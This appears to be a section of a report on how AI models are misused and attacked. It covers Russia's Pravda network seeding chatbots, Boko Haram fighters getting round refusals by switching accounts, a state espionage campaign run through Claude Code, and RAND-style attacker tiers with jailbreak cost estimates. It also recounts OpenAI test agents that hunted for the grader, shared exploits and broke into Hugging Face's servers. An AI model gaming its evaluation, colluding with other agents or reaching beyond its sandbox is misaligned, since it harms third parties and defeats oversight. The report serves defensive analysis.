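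Because the sites have so few human readers, many researchers think the operators are writing for chatbots, which might absorb the articles in training or find them when searching the web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls this aim almost certain, and reports that the network's articles are in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training data. The network also gives European readers access to Russian outlets that the EU has banned.

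Researchers disagree about how well the Pravda network influences chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions, chose obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and didn't separate answers that endorsed a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each, and 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, but used them to support a false claim in only four.

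Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reputable sources have published so little that a search turns up mainly unreliable ones. Nearly all the citations came in reply to very specific questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if the network had corrupted the models themselves, the citations would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

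A much larger test supports the low figure. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the Kremlin's narratives even when the question was about one of them, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

But *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claims being tested in about 70% of their answers. GDI asked only about topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and it included answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. Mistral's answers were also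 inconsistent. GDI asked it eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Some answers confirmed the capture, and others reported no evidence of it.

These results are compatible, because an attacker can create a data void by inventing an event. Reputable outlets won't have covered it, so the only reports are his. If Alyukov and colleagues are right, the weakness is in what chatbots find when they search, not in what they learned in training, but an attacker can exploit it either way. The harm then depends on how often people ask about invented events, which none of these tests measured. If only one question in a million is about such an event, chatbots would mislead very few people even if they failed on 70% of those questions.

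Blocking the worst sites may not help much. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in its search results for one answer out of 34 instead of 30. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, but we would expect this result if the same claims also appear on sites that aren't on the list.

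Money probably doesn't limit the network. If translating and posting an article costs one cent, 3 million articles a year cost $30,000. The network does lack credibility, since chatbots usually find better sources. The EU imposed sanctions on Tigerweb and its founder in 2025, but in February 2026 twenty of the network's sites still carried a story about a phone call between the Ukrainian president and the Belgian prime minister that probably never took place. The network harms the readers it misleads and Ukraine, which can block the sites at home but not abroad.

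People who pay for propaganda may not get their money's worth. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Because influence is hard to measure, a sponsor may settle for counting articles, a proxy that a contractor can inflate. The sponsor could then keep spending more than the results are worth to him, and even the spending cap would fail.

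### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram about its use of AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of Boko Haram's main factions used AI to help with weapons, plan attacks, keep operations secret and review them afterwards. Juelich says in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* that the factions had AI units and organised training in using chatbots. The German broadcaster DW reports that the chatbots included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

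The fighters wanted to win battles and survive them. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one as saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." A commander who thinks an answer will save several of his men would presumably pay far more for it than a chatbot subscription costs. DW also reports that extremists in online channels share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, so some groups have very little money but still use the models.

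Refusals did not stop Boko Haram either. Safety filters did not reliably prevent misuse, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, and Juelich comments in HSToday that trained groups switch accounts and keep coming back. Closing an account briefly delays such a group, but it might persuade a lone amateur to give up.

The groups used AI only for conventional fighting, although some former members said their group had once considered weapons that could cause mass casualties. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that terrorist groups with close ties to local people might hold back because they depend on those people for recruits, resources and legitimacy, and risk losing all three if they kill indiscriminately. Even a group willing to do so needs materials and organisation as well as knowledge.

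Nigerian soldiers and civilians suffer the losses. Interviews can't show how many attacks would have failed without AI, and former members may misremember or exaggerate. ADF Magazine adds that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so they describe models much weaker than today's.

### Espionage

Timm and colleagues mention that states have used AI models in cyberattacks. Anthropic disclosed the best-known case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company concluded that a group working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

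The attacker wanted intelligence, which can be worth almost any amount to a government. But it is easier to set an upper limit on the value of using AI to get it. If a team of human hackers could have stolen the same secrets for $200,000, a rational government would pay at most $200,000 for an AI that did the job equally well, however valuable the secrets were. That limit doesn't apply when AI makes possible an operation that the government couldn't otherwise have staffed.

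Claude's mistakes held the campaign back. It sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. This obstacle has probably shrunk since, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the AI Security Institute's test network. Anthropic also closed the group's accounts, though a state can easily open new ones. The organisations whose data the group stole bore the loss, which Anthropic's report doesn't estimate.

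### Agents in pursuit of a test score

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not trying to make money or cause damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat, shared what they found with one another, and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems.

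Most of them had the correct answers by then. They had read the published description of the test, which says that a correct answer counts only if the agent found it by the intended method, and they expected OpenAI's grader to check this. The grader did not check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, summarises their counts. About 700 agents took part, and 97 of 100 that joined in the busiest hour were looking for information about the grader or access to it.

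Graber also models the decision to join. An agent attacks only if it thinks the probability that the grader checks its method is higher than

h / (h + a),

where h is the danger the agent sees in attacking and a is how far the agent and its peers could alter the record that the grader would check. If h is 1 and a is 3, an agent needs to be more than 25% confident that the grader checks. If h rises to 3, it needs to be more than 50% confident. This resembles Becker's calculation for burglars, with a score in place of the loot. Graber notes that the model covers the hundreds of agents that joined in, and not the few whose discoveries made the attack possible.

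These agents attacked Hugging Face from outside, but like a model in training, they used the developer's computing power, so no budget of their own limited them. The exploit's actual value to them was zero, so r has no finite value. The agents gained control of dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. The attack also disrupted OpenAI, which paused part of its training and still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in late August. The headline of Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, puts the cost to OpenAI in the millions.

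Two other precautions, neither in place during the test, might have stopped the agents. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

### Budgets and substitution

Attackers who don't seek profit still have limited money and skills. Suppose a hostile group has a budget B and can do at most k dollars of damage for each dollar it spends. The total damage is then at most kB, which can be enormous even if B is small. In the illustrative figures for the September 2001 attacks, B was $500,000 and k was at least 30,000. A limited budget protects the defender only if k is also low for every method the group might use.

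Terrorist groups seem to switch methods when one becomes harder to use. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler tested this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell, but assassinations rose.

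Suppose a group has $10,000. One method costs $1,000 per attack and does $100,000 of damage, so the group can attack ten times and do $1 million of damage. Another costs $2,000 per attack and does $120,000 of damage, so the group can attack five times and do $600,000 of damage. The group prefers the first. If the defender raises the cost of the first method to $5,000, the group switches to the second. Damage from the first method falls to zero, but total damage falls by only 40%, so anyone who measured only the first method would overestimate how well the defence worked.

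The same goes for a group that tries other AI providers after one model refuses it. But substitution can also help the defender. If safeguards against chemical weapons lead a group to use conventional explosives instead, people may still die, but probably far fewer. Defenders therefore gain most by making the most destructive methods the hardest to use.

### Planning by the attacker's resources

A defender who can't tell what an attack is worth to the attacker can instead ask what the attacker is able to do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND about preventing the theft of AI models, takes this approach and sorts attacks into five tiers by the effort behind them.

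| Tier | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One capable person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists for a year | Up to $10 million |
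| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists for years | Up to $1 billion |

Each tier has a matching security level, a set of measures that would probably stop an attack of that kind. A company picks a level without guessing whether the attacker wants money, secrets or revenge. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet protect itself against attacks in the fifth tier.

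The tiers concern stolen models, but they also help in judging jailbreak prices. FAR.AI's estimates of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, in every domain except biology, are within an amateur's budget. Its lower bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds the budgets of the first two tiers but would be a minor expense for a crime syndicate. An attacker would also need the time and skill that the tiers list separately.

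A company that plans by attackers' resources would waste most of its money if it prepared for the fifth tier everywhere, because a state that could spend $1 billion on one operation won't do so for every target. To choose a tier, the company still has to judge how much damage an attack could do and who would want to do it, and the tiers were meant to avoid some of that judgment.

AI also lets attackers do more with each budget. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, an amateur with $1,000 could take over a company network five times, if it were as undefended as the institute's. A defence designed in 2024 to stop one person working for several days may not stop the same person with a team of agents, so the measures for each tier need regular revision.

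The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit any of the tiers. They had no budget of their own, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs in parallel. To plan for another accident like this, a company would have to estimate how much computing power an AI developer might leave without adequate supervision.
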